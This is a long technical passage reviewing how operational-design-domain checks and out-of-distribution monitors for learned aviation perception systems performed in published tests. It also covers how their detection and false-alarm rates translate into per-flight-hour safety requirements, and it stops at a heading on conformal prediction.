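In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) show that a learned component's specified range can be wider than the range its training data adequately cover. They assign the component the take-off part of an aircraft's flight envelope, which is the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number. The specification covers Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet, but they restrict the model itself to 0 feet and above because they have too few take-off data from below sea level. Taken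 literally, that limit would exclude Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, which is about 11 feet below sea level.

The specification can be wrong too. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a limit of Mach 0.4 is too low if the system is meant for them. A monitor enforcing that limit would reject flights the system was supposed to handle.

Kaakai and colleagues also sort the data a model may encounter into categories, and applying a simple box to their examples shows which ones it can catch:

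| Category | Example | Result of a box check |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: ordinary data inside the ODD | An ordinary take-off at Mach 0.2 | Correctly accepts |
| Outlier: data outside the ODD | Mach 0.45 at 5,000 feet | Correctly rejects |
| Infeasible corner case: extreme values that do not occur together | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there is no runway | Wrongly accepts |
| Inlier: an error that looks ordinary | 20,000 feet, which a scaling mistake turns into 2,000 | Wrongly accepts |
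| Novelty: data that look ordinary because the ODD lacks a parameter | A take-off in much warmer air than the training data cover | Wrongly accepts |

In the novelty example, sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. The model receives an ordinary-looking Mach number and responds as if the air were at the usual temperature. Kaakai and colleagues use a drop from Mach 0.3 to 0.225, which exaggerates the effect, since air 20°C warmer would lower it only to about 0.29. They argue that a monitor may not be able to detect novelty, because engineers would have included temperature in the ODD if they had known it mattered and could measure it. For inliers, they suggest comparing independent inputs of different kinds, much as avionics systems compare sensors.

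*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design process meant to find the missing parameters. Engineers first describe how people will use the system and list its operating conditions, then identify which functions a learned component will perform. Next they write the component's ODD as a table that gives each parameter's permitted range, expected distribution and source. They then use the ODD to help choose the model's inputs and design.

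Many of the limits come from calculation rather than from data. In the table for VCAS, each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the system looks up to 60 seconds ahead. If one aircraft climbs while the other descends, they could close a gap of 10,000 feet in that time, so the table sets that as the largest difference in altitude. For a related system that advises pilots to turn, Werner and colleagues list 16 parameters, while an earlier ODD from a research consortium had six. The additions include the type of aircraft and how quickly it can turn.

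A longer table isn't necessarily more realistic. Both tables assume that pilots react in 0 seconds, which is impossible, and list no source that a monitor could use to check the reaction time. The format also doesn't let one parameter's range depend on another's, although EASA's definition of an ODD calls for this where appropriate. A monitor built directly from the table would therefore accept any combination of values that are each in range, including combinations that the training data doesn't cover.

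Werner and colleagues let engineers search existing datasets for parameters they have overlooked, but not generate the ODD from the data alone, because a dataset may not represent real operations. They found EASA's guidance unclear on whether data may define the ODD. Johann Christensen, an author of both 2026 papers, does generate the ODD from data in the work on kernels, which is meant to help where experts cannot write down all the limits. That paper acknowledges that its method finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The resulting envelope therefore includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and excludes safe ones that nobody recorded.

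The second problem was large in the collision-avoidance data. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold to reject 10% of familiar records and tested the envelope on points known to be inside or outside the specified ODD. More than 99% of the points it accepted were inside the ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the points inside the ODD for VCAS and 46% for the system that advises turns. The recorded encounters did not cover large parts of the specified ODD. Designers who find such a gap can collect more data or narrow the specification. Otherwise, they must either reject inputs that the specification permits or rely on the model where they have no examples.

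## How have detectors performed on aviation tasks?

Most published aviation tests of these monitors involve camera-based systems that detect runways, people, other aircraft or taxiway centrelines. The most detailed results come from the runway detection system.

### Three monitors on a runway finder

Dario and colleagues placed three monitors in series around their network. An ODD monitor enforces the approach cone, and an OOD monitor checks the four image properties. After the network runs, a box monitor checks values from the network's last layer before the output.

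The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. The team counted the network's box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 0.7, measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Many studies require only 0.5. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

Three metrics describe what a monitor does to n test images:

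- safety gain = images the network got wrong and the monitor rejected / n
- residual hazard = images the network got wrong and the monitor accepted / n
- availability cost = images the network got right and the monitor rejected / n

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's own error rate. The last column of the table is the residual hazard divided by the share of images accepted.

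| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors stopped 48% of the network's errors but rejected 41% of all images, so the network was only slightly more reliable on the images they accepted than on the full set.

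The OOD monitor rejected 19.1% of the images, including about 91 that the network had got wrong. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 85 errors, so the monitor's advantage could easily be luck. The box monitor did better, rejecting 10.6% of the images and catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

About 20.5% of the test images lay outside the approach cone, and the ODD monitor correctly rejected them under the specification. The metrics still penalize most of those rejections because the network detected the runway in those images.

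The OOD monitor's false alarms are harder to justify. Its 1% cut-offs imply that it should reject about 4% of familiar images, or 8% if they apply at both ends of each range, but its actual rejection rate was more than twice the higher figure. Images from outside the cone explain little of the excess, because the OOD monitor also rejected 18% of the images that the ODD monitor had accepted. The small number of training runways is a more likely cause. An image of a new runway beside pale sand or dark forest could have unusual brightness or saturation even if the runway was no harder for the network to find.

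Dario and colleagues argue that the three monitors complement each other, since their combined safety gain of 9.7 percentage points is close to the sum of their separate gains, 12.7 points. If monitors with these success rates caught errors independently, their combined gain would be about 10.2 points. The monitors therefore overlap little, but this alone doesn't show that each one catches its own type of threat. The team concludes that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

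### Fog, blur and noise

The OOD monitor was much more active on the artificially damaged copies of these images, though not always when the network needed it.

| Damage to the image | Network's error rate | Images the OOD monitor rejected | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Frosted blur, light | 27.2% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 14.4% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 13.4% |
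| Frosted blur, heavy | 40.7% | 71.7% | 12.4% | 43.3% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 100% | 0% | 57.9% |
| Fog, heavy | 29.3% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
| Noise, light | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0% | 67.9% |
| Noise, heavy | 81.6% | 100% | 0% | 18.4% |

With heavy noise, the monitor rejected every image, so it let no errors through. It also rejected nearly every image with light noise, although the network still found the runway correctly in about two-thirds of those images. In the heaviest fog, the network was right 71% of the time, but the monitor discarded nearly all of its correct answers.

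Frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, had the opposite result. At the medium level, the network made almost twice as many errors as on clean images, but the monitor's rejection rate hardly changed, and it accepted 85% of the images that the network got wrong. This is probably because the blur scrambles pixels over short distances, which leaves the overall brightness, colour and mix of grey levels almost unchanged. The monitor therefore responded to changes in four simple image properties, and the size of those changes was a poor guide to how much the damage harmed the network.

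The box monitor, which did best on clean images, did badly on damaged ones. With heavy noise, it rejected only 6% of the images the network got wrong, but 46% of those the network got right. This may be because it examines values for each box the network draws, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway in the noise. A missed runway may be less dangerous than a box in the wrong place, since the system can at least detect that it has no position, but the metrics count both as the same error.

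### Detecting people from a drone

Torens and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), flight-tested their landing-pad monitor in October 2022. They used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. Twelve flights produced 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 objects for the network to find.

Across all flights, 74% of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins. Within the network's ODD, those figures rose to 96% and 87%. The improvement is large, but six of the twelve flights deliberately broke the ODD's limits, for example by flying at 80 metres, flying at 15 metres per second, or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. If half the mannequins in the sample appeared in images from inside the ODD, the network found only about 15% of the others. Flights that strayed just past the limits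 would probably have shown a smaller difference.

The results support the choice of limits, because the network did much worse outside them. They do not measure how much the limits reduce availability, which would require counting the images outside the limits that the network handled correctly. The network also missed about one mannequin in eight under permitted conditions, and no ODD monitor could prevent those misses.

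For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy stayed much the same, but the edge amount fell sharply. It was never above 0.01 with the tape and never below 0.1 on the other flights, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly.

The runway monitor used the same edge measure but missed most errors under light and medium frosted blur. The two tests differed in the type and strength of blur and in the backgrounds. All the drone's pictures came from one airfield, where the normal amount of edges may vary little. The runway monitor's limits had to allow for many landscapes, which would make a moderate loss of detail harder to detect. The tape test also covered only one fault at one strength, and the team compared the two groups after the flights instead of setting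 a threshold beforehand.

The monitor ran on the drone's computer but did not control the autopilot. An operator on the ground saw its results on a video display, with a warning light and a count of recent images from outside the ODD. The flights therefore show that the checks can run on board in real time, but not how often the checks would abort a safe landing.

### Recognising that there is no runway

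Some of the best results come from tests in which the unfamiliar images contain no runway. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a landing system that the Swiss company Daedalean studied with the FAA. One network finds the runway and crops the image around it, and another measures the runway's position within the crop. The team flew the system on a Cessna 182 in Florida in March 2021, in two flights with 18 approaches.

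An OOD detector protects the measuring network. The main unfamiliar input it has to catch is a crop of something that the finding network mistook for a runway. The team collected crops of this kind in flight and tested several thresholds, expressed as multiples of the 99th percentile of the training scores:

| Threshold | Real runways accepted | Accepted crops that showed a runway |
|---|---|---|
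| 0.60 | 95.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 96.4% | 98.6% |
| 1.06 | 99.1% | 87.6% |

This table counts an accepted runway as the positive result. The original paper gives these figures as recall and precision and describes a rejection as the positive result, but recall rises as the threshold loosens, which makes sense only if acceptance is the positive result.

The usual method, setting a threshold from familiar data alone, would have worked less well here. A threshold that accepts 99% of training images is close to the one in the last row, where about one in eight accepted crops showed no runway. The team found a better threshold because it had examples of the false detections. It also tested the detector on the same examples it used to choose the threshold, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic.

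The real runways that the detector rejected were very far away, very close or hard to see. Rejecting a distant runway delays the guidance, but rejecting a very close one removes it just before touchdown.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* reports a similar test from Stanford University. Its network estimates the positions of a runway's four corners, and its monitor checks which of 512 patterns appear in the network's internal features. A simple classifier using only 34 of these patterns reached an AUROC of 96%. Most of the 34 appeared about equally often in images from two simulators and two satellite sources, which suggests that they represent the runway more than the image style.

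The "bad" inputs in this test were crops that left out all four corners of the runway. The classifier was trained on 70% of the normal and bad crops and tested on the remaining 30%, so it had already seen the kind of input it had to catch. The test did not cover fog, unusual surfaces or cases where the network misplaces a visible runway. According to the same paper, errors above two pixels can put the calculated aircraft position off by hundreds of metres. The network's median error was 1.9 pixels, but a minority of difficult images raised the average to 4.4.

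*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that estimates the uncertainty of its own answers. The paper reports well-calibrated estimates, finer than one pixel, that a fault detector could use.

### Spotting other aircraft

Daedalean also worked with EASA, on a system that detects nearby aircraft with a camera. A network searches each frame, and conventional software links the detections into tracks. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, propose three kinds of input monitor for it:

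- Checks on operating conditions such as altitude, speed, location and time of day.
- Image-quality checks such as brightness and contrast, either for the whole picture or for parts of it.
- A learned detector for differences that the simpler checks cannot describe.

Checking parts of the picture makes sense for this task, because another aircraft may occupy only a small area. A black helicopter against a black background is hard to see even if the rest of the picture is bright. The runway monitor's whole-image averages would not reveal this problem.

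The public version of the study gives no detection or false-alarm rates for these monitors, so it proposes a design but doesn't show that they work. One of its sample pictures is dark and has little contrast, yet the system found the aircraft in it. A strict image-quality limit would have rejected that correct detection.

Rejecting a frame also carries a risk here. Cima and colleagues class it as a hazardous failure if the system stops looking for traffic without telling the crew while another aircraft is on a collision course. For a fully autonomous aircraft, they class the same failure as catastrophic. They ask designers to calculate the probability that the detector misses unfamiliar data, but they do not calculate it for this system.

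### What changed after the first drone and taxiing tests

*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) shows how rejecting too much can reduce safety when a drone has to land in a city after a failure. A network labels each part of a low-resolution image as road, building, vegetation and so on, and the system proposes landing spots away from roads, cars and buildings. A monitor then runs the network again on each proposed spot at full resolution and rejects the spot if it finds anything unsafe. The monitor checks the network's answer in more detail rather than testing whether the image resembles the training data.

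The team used 70 images, which it also damaged in five ways:

| Images | Unsafe spots rejected | Safe spots rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 81.6% | 10.5% |
| Changed brightness | 86.3% | 16.5% |
| Fog | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Motion blur | 94.1% | 50.5% |
| Shifted pixels | 69.5% | 14.1% |
| "Pixel trap" sensor fault | 85.8% | 17.0% |

Fog made the monitor worse in both respects, and motion blur made it reject half the safe spots. A stricter version, which also rejected spots where the network's predictions were uncertain, caught 89.6% of the unsafe spots in undamaged images. But it rejected 18.7% of the safe ones, and the landing spots it chose were slightly more hazardous on average. If the monitor rejects every safe spot, the drone has to open its parachute wherever it is.

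Another version ran the network ten times with some of its connections randomly switched off, to measure how much its answers varied. The results barely changed, but each undamaged image took about 35 seconds instead of two, far too slow for an emergency. The study concluded that such monitors were not yet robust enough to ensure safety.

The drone study's three authors also worked on the 2026 runway study, which used over thirty times as many original images and separated checks on the input from checks on the network. Its results were no more reassuring. Both studies use the term "safety gain", but in the drone study it means the reduction in a hazard score for the chosen landing spot. That score accounts for what happens after a rejection, which the runway study's simpler version leaves out.

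In 2020, Byun and Rayadurgam added an autoencoder monitor to a prototype for taxiing aircraft and found that it could run in real time. They showed its scores for four example scenes: an ordinary stretch of runway, the runway's end, an area with skid marks and the runway's edge. The scores roughly matched how common each scene was in the training data. But skid marks are normal on a runway, so a monitor that stopped the aircraft at every scene that was rare in its training data would be a nuisance. They gave no detection or false-alarm rates and said that researchers still need ways to evaluate such monitors.

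Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) lists avoiding unnecessary stops on the runway as a goal of its taxiing demonstration. Cima and colleagues describe the monitors in what appears to be the same system. One used satellite and inertial measurements to check how far the aircraft had strayed. Another compared the network's estimate of the centreline with that of a conventional vision algorithm, and an autoencoder checked for unfamiliar images. The designers called the autoencoder "not a trusted component" and did not rely on it to keep the aircraft safe.

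By 2023, researchers were measuring what happened to the aircraft. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) used an autoencoder as a monitor and connected it to a backup controller in the X-Plane flight simulator. A network estimated the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and the aircraft had to stay within six metres of the centreline. The autoencoder was trained only on clear morning images. Between 13 and 19 seconds into a run, the simulator began to degrade the view, for instance by darkening it. The aircraft would have failed in more than 80% of the runs that the monitor interrupted if the monitor had not stepped in.

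This is better evidence than a detector score because it counts failures that the whole system avoided. But up to a fifth of the interruptions were unnecessary, even though the researchers had deliberately degraded the images. Failures are rare on an ordinary clear day, so a much larger share of interruptions could be false alarms.

*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) trained a detector to recognise images that led to failures, rather than unfamiliar images. To find these failures, it calculated the starting positions from which a simulated taxiing aircraft would leave the runway within eight seconds, for 12 combinations of runway, cloud and time of day. The detector learned, for example, that a view could cause a failure in one condition but be safe at night, because the runway lights helped the network judge its position. An autoencoder trained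 only on daytime images would probably have treated the night view as more suspicious. Because the detector depends on the failures that the simulation produced, it may not recognise others.

### Which findings depend on the test set

Every study that measured both missed detections and false alarms found a trade-off between them. In the runway, landing-guidance and drone tests, stricter thresholds or extra monitors caught more bad inputs but also rejected more good ones. Performance varied widely with the type of damage in both studies that compared several types. The four image properties worked perfectly against one kind of blur and hardly at all against another, so an average over all the damaged images would be a poor guide to performance on any particular hazard.

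The high separation figures depend heavily on which bad inputs the researchers chose. A crop without a runway is easier to recognise than a clear picture of a runway whose position the network gets wrong. The ratio of good to bad inputs also matters. In the test by Balduzzi and colleagues, 98.6% of accepted crops showed a runway. If the test set contained equal numbers of real runways and false detections, the detector accepted about 1.4% of the false ones. If it contained ten real runways for every false detection, the detector accepted about 14% of them.

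The mix of images also affects how much a monitor reduces availability, but more for some monitors than others. If only 2% of images in service came from outside the approach cone, the runway study's ODD monitor would reduce availability by about 1.6% instead of 15.9%. The OOD monitor would still reject roughly a fifth of the images at runways like those in the test. Training on more runways might lower that rejection rate, but testing on runways the network was trained on would only hide it.

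## What error rates per flight hour do detector scores amount to?

Researchers report a detector's errors as shares of inputs, such as 5% of familiar images rejected, while aviation rules limit failures per flight hour. Converting these shares to hourly rates requires multiplication and an assumption about how successive errors are related, and the choice of assumption can change the result by a factor of billions.

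### False alarms per hour

If a detector makes K decisions an hour and rejects a familiar input with probability p, then on average

rejections per hour = K · p.

At ten decisions a second, K is 36,000 decisions per flight hour. The usual benchmark threshold, which rejects 5% of familiar inputs, therefore produces 1,800 false rejections an hour. A threshold that rejects 1% still produces 360.

Suppose the safety assessment treats a false alarm as a major failure, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If decisions are independent and each rejection raises an alarm, the detector needs

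p ≤ 10⁻⁵ / 36,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which is about 180 million times smaller than 5%.

The limit is easier to meet for a system that runs only briefly. At 140 knots, an aircraft crosses the runway finder's approach cone in about 75 seconds, or 750 images at ten per second. If the average flight lasts two hours, that is 375 decisions per flight hour, and p can be as high as 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, which is still almost two million times smaller than 5%.

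### Why correlation decides the answer

Avionics engineers would add a persistence filter. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm only after ten consecutive rejections. If decisions are independent, the expected rate is

36,000 × 0.95 × 0.05¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹ alarms per hour,

where the 0.95 is there because each run of rejections has to start after an accepted input. On this calculation, an ordinary benchmark detector would meet the limit with a margin of about 3,000.

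But images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so their scores are too. Suppose the view changes every ten seconds and the score stays constant in between. An hour then contains 360 scenes, the detector rejects 5% of them, and each rejected scene produces 100 rejections in a row. Every such run passes the filter, so there are about 18 alarms an hour. The detector rejects 1,800 images an hour, the same number as when the rejections were scattered, but they now come in blocks of 100.

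To remove these alarms, the filter has to require rejection to continue for longer than one scene. If scenes last ten seconds, getting below 10⁻⁵ alarms per hour takes more than 50 seconds of unbroken rejection, so that a false alarm would occur only if the detector wrongly rejected six scenes in a row. That would take up most of the 75-second approach.

Even the short filter adds a delay. The tenth rejection comes 0.9 seconds after the first, during which an aircraft at 140 knots travels about 65 metres. The delay grows if the detector misses some bad images. If it rejects each one independently with probability 0.9, a run of ten rejections takes 19 images on average, or almost two seconds. At a probability of 0.5, it takes 2,046 images, or nearly three and a half minutes. If the scores instead stayed constant throughout each scene, a detector that catches half of bad scenes would catch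 those within a second and never catch the rest.

Real correlation lies between these extremes, and guessing it is risky even in a well-understood system. *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (Dunik and Orejas, 2024) studies a satellite navigation monitor that compares the position calculated from all satellites with positions that each leave one satellite out. For certain landing approaches, the monitor is allowed a total probability of 4 × 10⁻⁶ for false alerts in the vertical dimension in 15 seconds. With one independent sample a second, each sample would get a fifteenth of that. But the errors persist for around 100 seconds, so a common shortcut was to treat the 15 seconds as a single sample and give each sample the whole 4 × 10⁻⁶.

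Dunik and Orejas simulated the errors and found that the right figure was about a third of the total. The 15 samples behave like roughly three independent ones, and the shortcut sets the false-alert probability per sample about three times too high. They could calculate this because they modeled the noise, with each error equal to a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a new random term. The correlation in an OOD detector's scores depends on terrain, weather and light. Engineers would have to measure it from long recordings of real flights, because a test set of separate still images doesn't contain it.

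### Missed hazards per hour

For missed detections, the calculation starts with how often the aircraft meets something unfamiliar:

hazard rate = r · m · d,

where r is the number of unfamiliar encounters per flight hour, m is the probability that the monitor misses an encounter, and d is the probability that the model then fails dangerously.

Suppose an aircraft has one unfamiliar encounter every 100 flight hours, the monitor misses 10% of them, and the model fails dangerously in 10% of those it misses. The hazard rate is

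0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ per flight hour,

a thousand times the limit for a hazardous failure. If r and d stay the same, the monitor has to catch 99.99% of encounters to meet the limit.

The equation uses the miss rate per encounter, so a miss rate per image can't simply go into it. A minute of haze is one encounter but produces 600 images. If the monitor misses each image independently with probability 0.1, it will almost certainly catch the haze within a few images. But if the haze gives all the images similar scores, the probability of missing every one stays near 10%.

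None of the aviation tests described so far measured r. Researchers choose how many foggy or blurred images to put in a test set, so the set can't show how often aircraft meet such conditions. Sensor engineers have service records, like the one behind the 17,500-hour figure for QF72's air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU). But *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (2019), on satellite faults, warns that failing to observe real faults makes the estimated rate too low. This is a bigger problem for unfamiliar inputs, because the obvious way to count them is with an OOD detector, which misses some.

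Researchers have measured m and d only for hazards they selected, and usually per image. They also tend to count wrong answers rather than danger to the aircraft. Under medium frosted blur, for example, the runway finder was wrong and its OOD monitor accepted the image 33% of the time. If every such error were dangerous, an aircraft could meet that blur at most once in about 3.3 million flight hours to stay within the hazardous limit. If the crew or another system caught 99% of the errors, once in about 33,000 hours would be acceptable. Choosing between these figures requires knowing how often the blur occurs and how reliably the crew or other systems would catch the errors.

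Dangerous errors on familiar inputs come on top of this rate.

### How control engineers did this for sensors

Researchers who wanted to replace spare sensors with calculations faced a similar conversion problem. Wheeler and colleagues compared the pair of altitude sensors described earlier with a single-sensor system, which predicts altitude from airspeed and the angle of climb, then compares the prediction with the sensor's reading.

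| System | Detection probability per sample | False-alarm probability per sample | Rejected samples per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two altitude sensors | 0.9995 | 0.0271 | About 1,950 |
| One altitude sensor and a prediction | 0.9977 | 0.0196 | About 1,410 |

The last column is the false-alarm probability multiplied by 72,000 samples an hour. With two sensors, the noise is independent from sample to sample, so the rejections are scattered. The prediction carries some of its error forward, so its rejections can cluster, and the number of separate alarms can't be calculated from the per-sample figures alone.

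Hu and Seiler (2013), in *A Probabilistic Method for Certification of Analytically Redundant Systems*, took the next step and calculated the failure rate of a whole system per hour. Their system has a main sensor, a backup and a monitor. When the monitor declares a fault in the main sensor, the system switches permanently to the backup. It can fail in three ways:

- Both sensors fail.
- The monitor raises a false alarm, and the backup then fails.
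- The main sensor fails, and the monitor doesn't notice in time.

If q is the probability that a given sensor fails within the hour, F the probability of at least one false alarm in that hour, and D the probability of detecting a fault in time, the system's failure probability is approximately

q² + F · q(1 − q) + (1 − D) · q(1 − q).

A false alarm can occur at any time during the flight hour, but the monitor must detect bad data within the time the aircraft can tolerate it. In Hu and Seiler's example, the system takes 100 samples a second and fails after 20 consecutive bad ones, so F accumulates over 360,000 samples and D over 20.

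Hu and Seiler's longer 2015 paper of the same title applies the method to actuators. In one of its examples, the best threshold gives a false-alarm probability of 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ per sample, which accumulates to 0.16 over an hour. The detection probability is 0.06 per sample and 0.73 over the 20 samples available.

Each component in these examples fails about once in 1,000 hours:

| System | Failure probability per hour |
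|---|---|
| One component | 10⁻³ |
| Two components and a monitor, fault no more than twice the noise | About 10⁻³ |
| Two components and a monitor, fault 3.5 times the noise | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two components and a monitor, fault ten times the noise | About 10⁻⁶ |
| Three components with voting | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The noise here is the standard deviation of the signal the monitor tests, and the monitored systems use the best threshold for each fault size. With large faults, two components and a good monitor are more reliable than three with voting, although the calculation leaves out errors in the monitor's model and failures of any extra sensors it uses. With small faults and a badly chosen threshold, the monitored pair can be less reliable than a single component, which happens whenever F is larger than D.

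An OOD detector at the usual threshold wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. At 100 independent decisions a second, it would discard a healthy main sensor after 0.2 seconds on average and leave the system on its backup for the rest of the flight.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system switches to. Gustafsson, Åslund and colleagues (2008), in *On Threshold Optimization in Fault Tolerant Systems*, worked this out for designs like the navigation system of the Swedish Gripen fighter, which has an independent backup. If p₁ is the probability that the main system fails and p₂ that the backup does, both small, then at the best threshold

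(extra detection probability) / (extra false-alarm probability) ≈ p₂ / p₁

for a small change in the threshold. Suppose a learned function fails on one flight in 1,000 and its fallback on one in 100,000. The ratio is 0.01, so it is worth accepting another percentage point of false alarms to gain just 0.01 points of detection. If the fallback fails on one flight in 100, the same increase in false alarms has to buy ten points. Gustafsson and colleagues also give an example in which even a correct alarm makes failure more likely, because the system switches to a less reliable sensor than the one it would otherwise have used.

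This calculation minimises the probability of total failure but does not account separately for the loss of a function, although aviation requirements often do. Without a limit on false alerts, designers could improve detection by alerting more often, and *Continuity and Availability Evaluation in Horizontal ARAIM* (2021) warns that the resulting interruptions would make a navigation system impractical or even unsafe.

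### When the noise is not Gaussian

Raising the threshold seems to be an easy fix for the altitude example. The example's false-alarm probability implies that the difference between two healthy sensors has a standard deviation of about 4.1 metres. If the differences are Gaussian, a threshold of 26 metres instead of 9 reduces false alarms to 10⁻⁵ per hour. The monitor would still detect the 28-metre fault on about two-thirds of samples, so it would normally catch the fault within a few tenths of a second.

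However, this relies on the Gaussian curve being accurate 6.4 standard deviations from the average, where almost nobody has data. Suppose turbulence doubles the noise's standard deviation 1% of the time. The threshold is then 3.2 standard deviations away during turbulence, and false alarms averaged over all flight time rise to about one an hour, roughly 100,000 times the intended rate. In a few minutes of ordinary data, noise with this occasional turbulence would look much like purely Gaussian noise.

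Hu and Seiler, in *Certification Analysis for a Model-Based UAV Fault Detection System* (2014), tested the assumption on a 1.9-kilogram unmanned aircraft. Their monitor predicted how fast the aircraft should roll and yaw in response to its commands, then subtracted the predictions from the measured rates. They had data from six fault-free flights, each 20 seconds long and sampled 50 times a second. They fitted a noise model to one flight and used the other five to check the false-alarm rate it predicted.

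Theory and data agreed at low thresholds. At higher ones, the real aircraft exceeded the threshold more often than the calculated upper bound allowed, especially in roll. Large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution, a pattern called a heavy tail. Hu and Seiler suspected that the cause was the aircraft's aggressive banking, which may have made the noise stronger at some moments than at others. Hu later noted a flaw in the proof of the bound, so exceeding the bound is weaker evidence of a heavy tail. But a direct comparison of the roll data with a Gaussian distribution also showed one.

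The small amount of data was a more basic problem. To reduce the effect of correlation, Hu and Seiler grouped the samples into blocks of a tenth of a second and used every other block, which left 500. The smallest nonzero false-alarm probability they could observe was therefore 1 in 500 per block. An hour contains 36,000 such blocks, so a limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour again means about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per block, which is about seven million times smaller than 1 in 500.

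OOD detectors have the same problem, and there is less theory to help solve it. Setting the threshold from recorded scores avoids the Gaussian assumption for false-alarm rates of 5% or 1%, but reaching 10⁻¹⁰ would require either billions of scores or an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

### What a test can demonstrate

If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so a test with no failures supports the statement

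λ ≤ 3 / T, with 95% confidence.

| Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

One failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7 / T. If the software changes, the engineers generally have to restart the test unless they can show that the earlier hours still apply.

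Butler and Finelli of NASA made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Ten copies running continuously would take more than 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure.

Testing several components separately and multiplying their failure probabilities assumes that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli showed that confirming this assumption would itself take impractically long testing. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both should fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If the true rate is once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would still most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers could wrongly conclude that the programs are independent.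 In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same objection applies to multiplying the miss rates of an ODD monitor, an OOD detector and a box monitor.

The argument doesn't rule out every measurement of software reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every such case. Butler and Finelli themselves accept that a slow system can be tested if engineers can run it much faster than real time.

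Simulation offers something similar for a vision model. At ten images a second, 300,000 hours is about 11 billion images, which a cluster scoring a million images a second could process in three hours. It is harder to make the simulated images resemble those from real flights and occur in the right proportions. If a simulator never produces low sun on wet asphalt, generating more images will not reveal how the detector handles it.

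When engineers know how often faults occur, they can convert a failure limit per hour into a limit per simulated fault. *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems* (Blanch, Walter and Liu, 2026) describes draft tests for satellite navigation receivers that check their own positions. A receiver may give a dangerously wrong position without an alert at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour, and testing this directly would take more than 300 million simulated hours. But the satellite operators' commitments imply that, in the standard case, a relevant fault is present in at most about 0.12% of hours. The testers therefore put a fault in essentially every trial and divide the hourly limit by 0.0012, which permits a failure probability of 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per trial.

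That reduces the test to about 380,000 trials, with 45 failures as the pass mark. A receiver at the limit would fail about 32 trials on average, and one with twice that failure rate would fail about 63, so the test should give the wrong result for either no more than about 1% of the time. The trials also use faults close to the worst case rather than typical ones.

Blanch and colleagues know r in the missed-detection equation, so they need to test only what happens after a fault. The same method would work for a learned model if somebody knew how often it met unfamiliar inputs. At one encounter per 100 flight hours, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour would allow one dangerous failure in 100,000 encounters. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 encounters without a dangerous failure. The test encounters would have to be representative of those in service, or deliberately harder.

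### What conformal prediction guarantees

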